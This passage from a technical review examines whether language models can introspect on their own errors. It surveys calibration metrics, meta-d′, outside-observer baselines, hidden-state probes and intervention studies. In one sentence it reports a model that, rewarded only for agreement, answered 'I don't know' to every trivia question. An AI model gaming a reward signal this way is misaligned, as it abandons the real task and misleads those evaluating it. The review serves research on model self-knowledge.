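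Differences between models affect any evaluation that pools their answers. When given the texts without any background, Claude Fable 5 got 94% of its matches right and DeepSeek V4 got 23%, though DeepSeek was far more confident. Pooling those two would give an AUROC well below 0.5. On a task where the more confident model was also the more accurate, pooling would give a high AUROC even if neither model's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

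### Better scores from clearer evidence

AUROC also depends on how good a model is at the task itself. Suppose a model has to say whether a sentence is positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, treats the model's evidence as a single number that tends to be higher for positive sentences. The distance between the average for positive sentences and the average for negative ones, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"). Researchers estimate it from the model's answers:

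d′ = *z*(share of positive sentences called positive) − *z*(share of negative sentences called positive)

The function *z* converts a proportion to a position on the normal curve. An ideal observer answers "positive" when the evidence is above the midpoint between the two averages, and is more confident the further the evidence is from that midpoint. With a d′ of 1, such an observer is right 69% of the time, and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.66. With a d′ of 2, the figures are 84% and 0.80. Both observers make the best possible use of their evidence, so the second has a higher AUROC because fewer of its cases are ambiguous, not because it assesses itself better.

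Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ shows how much of the available evidence the ratings reflect. If a model has a d′ of 2, but its ratings are as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1, the ratio is 0.5.

In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) applied this method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the". For each task, every model judged at least 10,000 sentences and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so the ratings reflected much but not all of the evidence. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank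 correlation of 0.9 with d′.

AUROC and the ratio can rank models differently. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral had on speech and writing, but Mistral had the higher ratio. The same problem affects the code study, where stated confidence scored 0.75 for GPT-4o and 0.71 for Qwen. The two models made different mistakes in different programs, so we can't tell from the gap which one assesses itself better.

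Meta-d′ doesn't readily apply to long answers because it assumes a choice between two options. Writing a biography or a program isn't such a choice, and treating the parts of the text as "right" or "wrong" may break the method's assumptions. A high ratio also wouldn't establish privileged access. Servajean and Servajean claim only that the models' ratings predict their errors, not that the models monitor themselves.

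### Whether training adds self-knowledge

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained models to judge their own knowledge better. The models answered a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, answered yes or no when asked whether they knew the answer. A "yes" scored 2 points if the trivia answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, while a "no" scored 1 point either way. A model therefore scores best by saying "yes" whenever its chance of being right is above one-half, a fairer threshold than the one-third in Pan's rewards. To train a model, the team made many slightly altered copies, scored them, and shifted the model's parameters toward the highest-scoring copies.

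They computed AUROC from the probability each model gave to "yes". For comparison, they trained copies of the models solely to improve their calibration.

| Qwen2.5 model | AUROC before | AUROC after calibration training | AUROC after the team's training | Right answers before (%) | Right answers after the team's training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
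| 3 billion | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 35.7 | 51.2 |
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 50.4 | 60.7 |

Calibration training cut the smallest model's calibration error from 80% to 8% but raised its AUROC by only 0.03. Its stated probabilities became far more realistic on average, but it learned little about which answers were wrong. The team's own training raised AUROC to about 0.75 for every model. The smallest model's result is the easiest to interpret because the larger two also answered many more questions correctly, which can change AUROC by itself.

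When the team rewarded only agreement between the answer and the "yes" or "no", the model replied "I don't know" to every trivia question and was always right to say that it didn't know the answer. Agreement is a poor measure even without such training. Gemini 3 Flash's replies agreed with its results on 90.7% of questions, but always saying "yes" would have agreed on 92.7%.

The rise to 0.75 could mean that the models learned to use information about their own knowledge, or that they learned which questions are hard. Park's team tested the trained models on three other sets of factual questions and in Chinese, Korean and Spanish. Most of the improvement carried over to the other sets, and the gains were smaller in the other languages. This rules out tricks that work only on the training questions, but not a surface cue to difficulty, such as the fame of the person in the question, which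 would work on almost any trivia in any language.

A test with invented facts is more informative, because nobody could use general knowledge to predict which questions the model would answer correctly. The team taught the smallest model half of a set of questions and answers about fictional events, then trained it on real trivia to judge its own knowledge. They measured its judgments with a score, calculated like d′, that compares how often it output "yes" for questions it got right with how often it did so for questions it got wrong. On the fictional questions, this score rose from 0.20 to 0.65, where 0 is chance.

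The model may just have recognized the questions it had seen before. That would fit its score, since it learned half of the set and then answered about half of the questions correctly. An outside observer wouldn't know which questions the model had seen, so recognition would still give the model information that the observer lacks. But recognizing a question isn't the same as checking an answer, and it wouldn't help a model find the wrong year in a sentence it had already written.

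## Comparing the model with an outside observer

It is tempting to take a good score at predicting a model's errors as a sign that the model can introspect, meaning that it can learn about its own state in a way that others can't. The argument runs as follows:

1. A model's flags, stated confidence or hidden states predict which parts of its output are wrong.
2. Cues that any reader can see don't explain why these predictions succeed.
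3. The predictions therefore draw on information that is private to the model.

The second premise needs a separate test, because a model may score well using only surface cues to difficulty, such as the obscure ships in the voyages example. Researchers have to give an outside observer the visible evidence and measure how well it predicts the model's mistakes.

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) shows how a model's report about itself can look introspective when it only follows visible cues. The study tested reports about temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. Comşa and Shanahan had earlier counted it as introspection when a model correctly inferred its temperature from a sentence it had just written. Song's team had four GPT and Gemini models write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and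 then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did, and neither kind of judgment was more accurate than guessing.

Judgments of correctness may work in a similar way. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a model also checked wrong answers it had not written. It replaced 75% of those that were hardest to reject, 93% of the easier ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. The model replaced less plausible answers more often, and another reader could judge plausibility too.

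### What counts as privileged access

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge*, most philosophers accept that people can grasp their own mental states in some way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which you can notice without watching your own behavior.

The idea needs adjusting for language models, because researchers can read every number inside one. Song, Lederman and colleagues count a process as introspection if it gives more reliable information about the model's internal states than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less. They compare the temperature reports to those of a sleeper who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone else used on them, and correctly announces a fever. Anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer and reported the same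 thing.

The natural outside observer for errors is another model that sees the question and the answer but not the first model's internal states. Its score is the outside-observer baseline. The two models need equal ability, since a weaker observer might score lower because it lacks the relevant facts, and a stronger one might score higher because it has the correct answer. If a probe is trained on thousands of the first model's labelled answers, the observer needs the same training, because the probe learns from those answers which subjects the first model is bad at.

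### Training an outsider on the model's record

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) devised the standard test, although they applied it mostly to a model's behavior rather than its errors. They recorded how a model responded to many prompts, then trained it to answer hypothetical questions about its responses, such as what the second character of its output would be. They trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Both then made predictions about the first model's responses to new prompts. Since both models had learned from the same record, any advantage the first model had in predicting itself should come from something outside that record.

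Llama 3 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behavior, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be explained by one model simply being better at this kind of prediction.

The advantage was limited to simple tasks. It disappeared for longer outputs and when the models had to predict the effect of a user's suggested answer. On that prediction task, the self-trained model scored 74.5% and the outsider 76.5%. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection* gave a less impressive explanation for the successes. When asked for the third letter of its response, the model may just work out the response and read off the letter. Another participant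 thought that if a model could do this reliably where models' responses differ, it would still suggest a minimal kind of introspection.

The ability to predict its own answers wouldn't help a model find its mistakes. A model could predict that it would write "1839" without detecting that the year is wrong.

A model could also beat an outsider just because it resembles itself more than the outsider does. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) controlled for this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including copies of the same OLMo 2 model trained from different random starting points, which know nearly the same things but have no access to each other's states. They asked 21 models questions such as which of two sentences was better English, and compared the answers with the probabilities that each model gave to the sentences. The more alike two models were, the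 better one's answers matched the other's probabilities. But a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict. Binder's team had trained models to report on themselves, while Song, Mahowald and Hu did not, so the two results can both be right.

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) applied Binder's test to models' behavior in ordinary conversations, including some mistakes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program and misstated the range of numbers that a function returns. It made this error in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The team trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether edits like this would change their own behavior, and also trained each to predict the other's. Each model's behavior was predicted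 as well by the other model as by the model itself.

Newer models provide some contrary evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had models make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then used each explanation to predict what the first model would decide in a slightly different case. The model's own explanations removed 30.2% to 35.9% of the predictors' errors, depending on the model family. Explanations from a model in another family that had made the same decision removed 28.0% to 33.2%. The model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

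Some of this advantage could also come from similarity. Two models may agree about one patient but weigh age and cholesterol differently, and each will tend to explain the decision by its own weighting. An explanation by a near copy of the model would be a better comparison. Mayne and colleagues also note that models that reason before answering can draw on that reasoning in their explanations, though the Gemma models, which don't reason first, still had a small advantage.

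### A reader that sees only the question

Even a very weak outside observer can predict a model's errors surprisingly well. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) trained two classifiers to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The first used only the output of a text encoder, which turns the question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. The encoder had 22.7 million parameters, less than a three-hundredth of Llama's size. The second classifier used Llama's hidden state at the point where its answer would begin.

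The table shows the AUROCs, with differences calculated before rounding. ParaRel and Mintaka contain short factual questions, and Explain calls for longer answers. "New subjects" means that the training and test questions came from different subject areas.

| Question set | Text encoder | Llama's hidden states | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
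| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Mintaka, new subjects and no two-choice questions | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The encoder's results on ParaRel make the probe's AUROC of 0.89 weaker evidence of self-knowledge. Llama's success on this set varies greatly by subject, so the encoder could do well by recognizing the subject. Faulty answer keys may also have helped. Seo and colleagues give the example of a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field, for which the key lists only "physics". If an evaluator marks other correct answers to such questions wrong, a classifier can predict the labels by learning which kinds of question have incomplete keys, without detecting anything about the model or about real mistakes.

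Seo and colleagues subtract the encoder's AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as the model's self-awareness. By this measure, Llama's self-awareness on ParaRel doubles when the subjects are new, even though its hidden states predict its errors much less well. They attribute this to the classifier relying more on information about the model once the shortcuts are gone.

Another explanation is that AUROCs don't add up in this way. Suppose two independent clues each have an AUROC of 0.80, and the evidence from each follows the normal curves of signal detection theory. The best way of combining them has an AUROC of 0.88. Subtraction would credit the second clue with only 0.08, although it is exactly as good as the first. Under these assumptions, the correct calculation uses squares:

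*z*(private)² = *z*(both)² − *z*(public)²

Here *z* is the same function as in the formula for d′. For ParaRel, the formula gives the private information alone an AUROC of 0.78 in the original test and 0.69 with new subjects. The private part shrinks with new subjects, whereas it doubled when calculated by subtraction. Real clues are unlikely to be independent or to follow normal curves exactly, so these figures aren't reliable estimates either. But the direction of the change depends on the method of calculation, so neither result is strong evidence.

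The rest of the difference may also not come from information that only Llama has. A tiny encoder can detect that a question is about chemistry, but it contains little information about how famous a particular chemist is. Llama's hidden states probably reflect the chemist's fame, and so would those of any other large model. Measuring how much of the difference is specific to Llama requires an outside model of about the same size.

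### Exchanging the predictor and the target

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, made this comparison with models of up to 72 billion parameters. The models wrote free-form answers to questions from the multiple-choice MMLU exam. The team then trained models to predict, with a "yes" or "no", whether an answer was right, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. Some predictors saw the question and the answer, while others saw only the question and the name of the model that would answer it.

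| Answers by | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Qwen itself | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama 3 70B | Llama itself | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama 3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

Qwen predicts both models' errors better than Llama does, so its advantage in predicting its own errors (the top two rows) doesn't by itself show that it has privileged access. Xiao and colleagues attribute the advantage to Qwen's greater knowledge, which would help it recognize wrong answers from either model. Qwen scored 83.5% on the exam, and Llama scored 78.3%.

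Averaging over both directions cancels out a general difference in skill. When the models saw only the question, their average AUROC was 0.755 on their own answers and 0.743 on each other's. When they also saw the answer, it was 0.813 on their own and 0.830 on each other's. The models may be slightly better at predicting themselves before seeing the answer, but the difference is too small to be convincing from two models, and it reverses when the answer is visible.

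The same calculation works for five smaller models that the team tested without any training. Each predicted its own errors and those of the other four. The average AUROC was 0.685 when models predicted their own errors and 0.694 when they predicted those of others. Qwen3 8B was the best at predicting every model's errors, and its lowest score was on its own answers.

Training on many models' records helped more in predicting a model's errors than being that model did. A copy of Qwen3 8B trained on the records of eight models, including its own, predicted Qwen3 8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.867, compared with 0.835 for a copy trained only on Qwen3 8B's record. The general predictor even did better on Phi-3-mini, whose record was not in its training data, than a predictor trained specifically on that model (0.876 against 0.853). In a version given only the chosen option and not the full response,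 removing the answering model's name lowered AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what these predictors learned must therefore apply to models in general, such as which questions are hard and which answers are wrong.

These results concern reports, because each predictor had to answer "yes" or "no". A model's hidden states could contain private information that does not appear in its reports, even after training. Detecting that information requires comparing the states themselves.

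### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Masked by Consensus* that earlier tests could have missed privileged access, and they compared hidden states directly. They gave the same questions to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. For each model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the other models' states to predict whether that model would answer correctly. The probes read the states at the end of the question, before the models had written anything.

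On complete sets of questions, a model's own states had no consistent advantage over another model's states in predicting its correctness. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. If Gemma's states contain private information about whether Gemma will succeed, that information will usually predict Llama's success as well. A probe on Gemma's states could therefore predict Llama's correctness as well as a probe on Llama's own states, even if both models had privileged access to their own correctness.

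The team solved this by testing the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions. Because exactly one model is right on each, any sign that Gemma will fail is also a sign that Llama will succeed, and a retrained probe could have learned to use this shortcut.

The table shows how much higher the AUROC of a model's own probe was than that of the best outside probe, averaged over layers. The outside models here also include a larger one, Qwen 3 32B. The AUROCs of the models' own probes are approximate because they are calculated from the published differences.

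| Model | Advantage, all TriviaQA questions | Advantage, TriviaQA disagreements | Own probe's AUROC on those disagreements | Advantage, MATH disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.53 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.50 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.57 | −0.004 |

Every model's own probe did better than the outside observers on the disagreements in all three sets of factual questions, but none did in the two sets of mathematical problems. The advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the later ones, which fits the idea that each model retrieves facts from its own memory. Whether a model can solve a mathematical problem seems to depend more on the problem itself, which is available to every model.

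Ashuach and colleagues report a factual advantage of about 5%, which appears to be the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score. For example, Gemma's advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA is 6.8% of the distance from the outsider's score of 0.50 to 1. The advantage is statistically significant in most of these comparisons, but Gemma's own probe scored only about 0.53, so it barely predicted which of these questions Gemma would get right. With the best layer instead of the average, the three models' own probes scored about 0.53 to 0.59 on factual disagreements.

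The questions on which models disagree are also unusual, because models tend to disagree at the edge of what they know, where any prediction is difficult. The team replies that difficulty alone should lower all probes' scores equally, but the outside probes' scores fell more. They did fall more, but the difference was small. On TriviaQA, Qwen's own probe fell from about 0.74 on all questions to 0.57 on the disagreements, and the best outside probe fell from about 0.75 to 0.56.

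Testing only on questions where the models disagree also lowers the outsider's score for a reason unrelated to difficulty. Suppose a probe on Gemma's states could detect perfectly whether Gemma would succeed, and used that to predict Llama's success. If the models agree on 80% of questions, the probe would be right on 80% of all questions but wrong on every disagreement, where its AUROC would be 0. Real probes mix this signal with others, so the effect is weaker, but the outsider is still likely to score lower than a reader who relied only on visible cues. Some of the measured advantage may therefore come from how the questions were selected.

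This objection casts doubt on the size of the advantage more than on its existence. Gemma's states can mislead a probe about Llama only if they contain information specific to Gemma, and by the same reasoning Llama's states probably contain information specific to Llama. A small text encoder would be a useful extra observer on the same questions because it has no answers of its own that could mislead the probe. For now, the study is reasonable evidence that models have a little private information about whether they will recall a fact, and that this information adds almost nothing to a prediction based on another model.

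Cues visible in the question account for much of the rest. When the team reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the model's hidden states for these lists, the probes kept 75% of their advantage over chance on TriviaQA and 54% on Mintaka. The lists still show what each question is about, so familiarity with the subject seems to explain much of the probes' success.

### From whole answers to their parts

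None of these comparisons shows whether a model has private information about which part of its answer is wrong. The probes that Seo's and Ashuach's teams used read the hidden states before the answer existed, and the predictors in Xiao's study evaluated whole answers. Every comparison was therefore between different questions, not between parts of the same answer.

A model's private information about a question may not help it locate a mistake in its answer. Before writing anything, a model might detect that it remembers little about the Beagle's voyage. That could lead to a low score for the whole answer, but it wouldn't show whether 1831 or 1839 was the mistake. A model could also have no private information at the start, then become uncertain when it has to choose a year. Tests on questions alone would miss that uncertainty.

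The closest evidence on finding mistakes within answers suggests that detection relies on cues visible in the text. Obeso's probes detected wrong names and dates almost as well in other models' answers as in the model's own, and in Gros and Devanbu's study a much smaller model found wrong lines of code about as well as the model that wrote them. But both studies pooled names, dates or lines from different answers, so an outside model could match the one that wrote the answers by recognizing which answers were bad, rather than which parts of them were wrong.

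### A test for location

In a direct test, two models of equal ability, A and B, would write long answers to the same questions. People would label the mistakes that the models make naturally, without help from either model. Both models would then score every name, date or step in both sets of answers. If the test uses probes, each probe would need the same number of labelled answers from the model that wrote the answers being scored. The researchers would compute AUROC within each answer, comparing dates only with dates and names only with names, and average the results.

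The test can be run after A has finished writing. In a standard transformer, the hidden states at a token depend on the model's parameters and the text up to that point, not on who chose the words. If A rereads its answer after the same question and in the same layout, it computes the same states as when it wrote the answer, apart from tiny rounding differences. B computes its own states from the same text. Pasting the answer into a new conversation would change A's states and might remove the information that the test is meant to detect.

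Suppose the within-answer AUROCs were as follows:

| Text by | Scored by A | Scored by B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.74 | 0.72 |

A beats B by 0.04 on A's text, but also by 0.02 on B's text, so part of A's lead is general skill. As with Xiao's models, the advantage of being the author is the models' average score on their own text minus their average score on each other's, which is (0.70 + 0.72)/2 − (0.66 + 0.74)/2 = 0.01.

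An advantage near zero wouldn't rule out privileged access, because the outsider has an advantage too. Models of equal ability have learned different facts, and A makes most of its mistakes on facts it hasn't learned. B may have learned that the Beagle returned in 1836. If A's access to its own uncertainty helped as much as B's knowledge of the facts A lacks, the two would cancel out. B's kind of advantage may be why the models in Xiao's study did slightly better on each other's answers once they could see them.

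The researchers could deal with this by adding a third model, C, of the same ability. They would combine B's scores for A's text with C's scores, and separately with A's own. Adding a second set of scores will usually improve the result, whichever model it comes from. If A's scores improve it more than C's do, they must contain something that another reader's scores lack. Each model would take each role in turn, so that being a better reader in general gave no model an advantage. Ideally, the three would be copies trained from different random starting points, like the OLMo models that Song and colleagues used, since these would know nearly the same facts. Similarity or general knowledge could then hardly explain an advantage for the model that wrote the text.

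The researchers would also need to run the comparison separately for each source of scores. If A's token probabilities or hidden states added information but its stated confidence didn't, A would have private information about where its mistakes are that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. They would need to count false alarms separately for answers without mistakes.

Such a test would need many answers because within-answer AUROCs are noisy. If the author's advantage varied from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.3, 900 answers would reduce the standard error to 0.01. That would be just enough to detect an advantage of 0.02, about the size that Ashuach's team typically found on factual disagreements.

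## Holding difficulty fixed and intervening on the model

A model that predicts its own errors better than an outside observer may just be better at estimating which questions are hard. Researchers can rule that out by comparing the model's right and wrong attempts at the same question. They can also test whether the model's report depends on its hidden states by changing those states and checking whether the report changes.

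### Right and wrong attempts at the same question

A model often gets a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, because it samples each token at random. If a model calculates a school's budget four times and gets the final figure right three times, a score that depends only on the question will be the same for all four attempts, so its AUROC will be 0.5. A higher AUROC has to come from differences between the attempts.

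Jan Kirin made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered logic questions that state a few facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin collected four answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict which would be right. The probe read the hidden states for the question and the first 48 tokens of the answer. Kirin tested it only on answers that hadn't stated a conclusion by that point, so it couldn't succeed by checking the conclusion.

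On the first set of questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. But the model makes more mistakes on questions that need longer proofs, so a probe could score well by recognizing those questions. Kirin therefore ran a second test on 1,164 new questions and added six facts about each question to the token-confidence baseline, including prompt length and the number of proof steps.

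| Information used in the second test | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Adding the hidden states to the full baseline raised AUROC by 0.053, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin calls this result unresolved. The test included 735 answers to 326 questions, but only 59 answers were wrong. The result also depended on how the software divided the questions into groups for choosing the probe's settings. The interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random divisions.

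Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question gave a clearer result. The test answers included 73 such pairs, from 43 questions. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. Kirin later scored all 237 such pairs in the second set, each with a probe that had not been trained on that question, and the right answer scored higher in 71% (65% to 77%). Difficulty therefore can't explain all of the probe's success.

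Kirin could not establish the same result in two other settings. On grade-school mathematics problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly (interval 45% to 61%). On the logic questions with a closely related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (46% to 67%). Both intervals include chance (50%), but neither rules out a modest effect.

Such tests need many questions, because a question is useful only if the model gets it right on some attempts and wrong on others. Just 130 of the 1,164 logic questions met this condition. The results therefore apply to questions near the limit of what the model can do, and may not hold for mistakes it makes every time.

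### Differences that a reader can see

Comparing two attempts at the same question holds difficulty fixed, but the texts still differ. In 78% of Kirin's 237 pairs, the wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the rest. Kirin suggests that the model may be hurrying toward a wrong answer, and a reader might notice that too. A simple classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in the same text ranked 76% of all 237 pairs correctly, and the probe ranked 71%.

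Comparing attempts at the same question rules out the question's difficulty as an explanation, but no version of this comparison can rule out the visible text. A model's hidden states depend only on the text so far, so a probe's scores for two attempts can differ only once their texts do, and an outside reader can see that difference. Researchers therefore still need an outside observer to find out whether the model has privileged access.

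Kirin's comparison also covers whole answers, so it doesn't test localization. Within-answer AUROC does, but some parts of an answer are harder than others, and an error score could be tracking that difficulty. Researchers could control for this by comparing the same step in different attempts. If a model calculated the school budget many times, they could compare the attempts in which it wrote 120 × 3 = 320 with those in which it wrote 360. A higher error score for 320 couldn't be due to the difficulty of the multiplication, which is the same in every attempt. But any reader who can multiply would also reject 320, so this test would also need an outside observer for comparison.

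### Turning confidence up and down

A probe can predict errors from information that the model never uses. Kirin tried to improve the model's answers by adding directions to its hidden states, including some taken from earlier probes. None of the seven methods consistently changed how often the model succeeded, although the tests were small.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, looked instead at whether a model chooses to answer. They asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence in the first round predicted when it would abstain, and this effect was about ten times as large as that of question difficulty.

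To test whether confidence causes abstention, the team changed the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B. They chose 50 questions that the model had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. They averaged the hidden states at the end of the prompt for each group, then subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. Adding this difference to the hidden states should make the model more confident, and subtracting it should make the model less confident. Because all 50 answers were right, the difference shouldn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones.

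On 500 other questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without intervention. With the strongest interventions the team tried, it abstained 66.5% of the time when they lowered its confidence and 7.0% when they raised it. This difference of 59.5 percentage points shows that the model's behavior depends on something in these hidden states.

The team sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of the model's best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they found may represent both confidence and a tendency to choose the abstain option. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26% to a change in how the model acts on a given level of confidence. But Gemma always chose the most probable option, so it abstained whenever abstaining was more probable than its best answer. The shift in probability is therefore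 almost the same as the behavior it is supposed to explain.

The team also asked each model, in a separate prompt, to rate its confidence in its first answer. In all four models, these ratings improved predictions of abstention beyond what token probabilities alone could provide. However, the ratings were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Acting on doubt without knowing what is wrong

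A model can use a confidence signal without knowing which of its answers are wrong. GPT-4o got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer all of them. If it had known which ones, it could have avoided every mistake by abstaining on just those. When it was allowed to abstain, it did so on 56.6% of the questions and still got 13.4% of all the questions wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

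The results for Gemma are similar. With its confidence at the lowest setting, it answered 33.5% of the questions and was right on 59.2% of those. At the highest setting, it answered 93% and was right on 53.7%. If raising its confidence only added answers and left the others unchanged, it was right on about 51% of the questions it added, so the answers it had withheld were nearly as accurate as the ones it had given.

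Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe to predict, from Gemma's hidden states just before it answered, whether the answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for token confidence. After the team accounted for token confidence and stated confidence, the remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51). They conclude that confidence drives abstention, rather than privileged access to whether the answer is right.

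The experiment can't test localization, because each answer was a single number from a list. To show that a model used confidence to locate an error, researchers would have to change its confidence in one date in the Darwin answer and see it reconsider only that date.

### How a question can disturb the answer

Asking a model about its state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, studied this with ratings of mood rather than judgments about errors. They trained probes for four states, which they call wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity, in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model then had 100 conversations of ten turns. After each turn, they asked the model to rate its state, such as how happy it was, from 0 to 9, then removed the question before the conversation continued.

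The probe's score at the start of the model's answer to the rating question differed from its score at the start of the model's next ordinary reply by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Asking about the length of the model's previous response had an equally large effect, so the difference doesn't depend on asking about feelings.

The ratings also matched the state after the question better than the state before it. When the probe's score for the previous response was one standard deviation higher, the rating was on average only 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For the score taken after the question, the range was 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations. This difference may be partly due to the probe detecting the rating itself, since the later score comes from the same computation that produces the rating.

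Martorell and Bianchi also changed the hidden states along each probe's direction. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of a model and a state, but in only 9 of the 32 was the rating more strongly associated with the probe for its own state than with the probes for the other three. A state can therefore influence a rating even when the rating is a poor measure of that state.

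Questions about mistakes could have the same problem. Asking "Are you sure about 1839?" may create doubt that wasn't there when the model wrote the year. In an ordinary transformer, the question can't change the hidden states already computed at "1839", and the model can still use them when it replies. However, Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that the models' ratings drew on earlier states. A test of error localization should therefore measure the hidden states at each date before asking the question, then check whether the model's report matches them.

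### Locating a change in the computation

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) tested whether models could report changes to their own computation. Ferrara altered hidden states or other internal components in eight models with up to 15 billion parameters, then asked the models whether anything had changed. In matched "sham" runs, Ferrara asked the same question without changing anything, so always answering "yes" gave a model no advantage.

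The largest test covered two models and 11,216 pairs of real and sham runs. The models' answers distinguished real from sham runs with an AUROC of 0.5007, practically no better than guessing. Yet the information was present in their hidden states, where linear probes detected the changes with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other (chance was 50%). Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to report such changes. That copy then correctly identified all 100 new changes and all 100 sham runs, so the test could detect accurate reports.

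There was one partial exception, in a smaller test. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B always answered that nothing had changed, but it stated lower confidence after a real change (0.62 on average) than after a sham one (0.86). The AUROC of this confidence was 0.647 (interval 0.572 to 0.723). But the change might have lowered the stated confidence directly, without the model detecting anything about its own state. Ferrara calls this kind of effect "first-order leakage". It could also explain the result whenever researchers change a model's hidden states and its ratings move.

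Ferrara also asked three of the models which layer had changed. In 1,184 trials with a real change, they declined to name a layer 967 times, gave an unusable reply 129 times and gave a number 88 times. Ferrara did not score these guesses against chance, so the study doesn't show whether models can locate the change. The three models have between 28 and 42 layers, so random guessing would get two or three of the 88 right, and a few correct guesses would not show any ability.

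Even a perfect score on this task wouldn't show that a model can locate errors in its text. A model could correctly report that someone had altered layer 20 and still fail to flag 1839 as the wrong year for the Beagle's return, or it could flag the year without being able to detect a change to its layers. Ordinary mistakes usually involve no outside interference, since a model that has learned a wrong date may produce it in the same way as a right one. For the same reason, Ferrara's negative result doesn't show that models can't find their own mistakes.

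### What would count as introspective error localization

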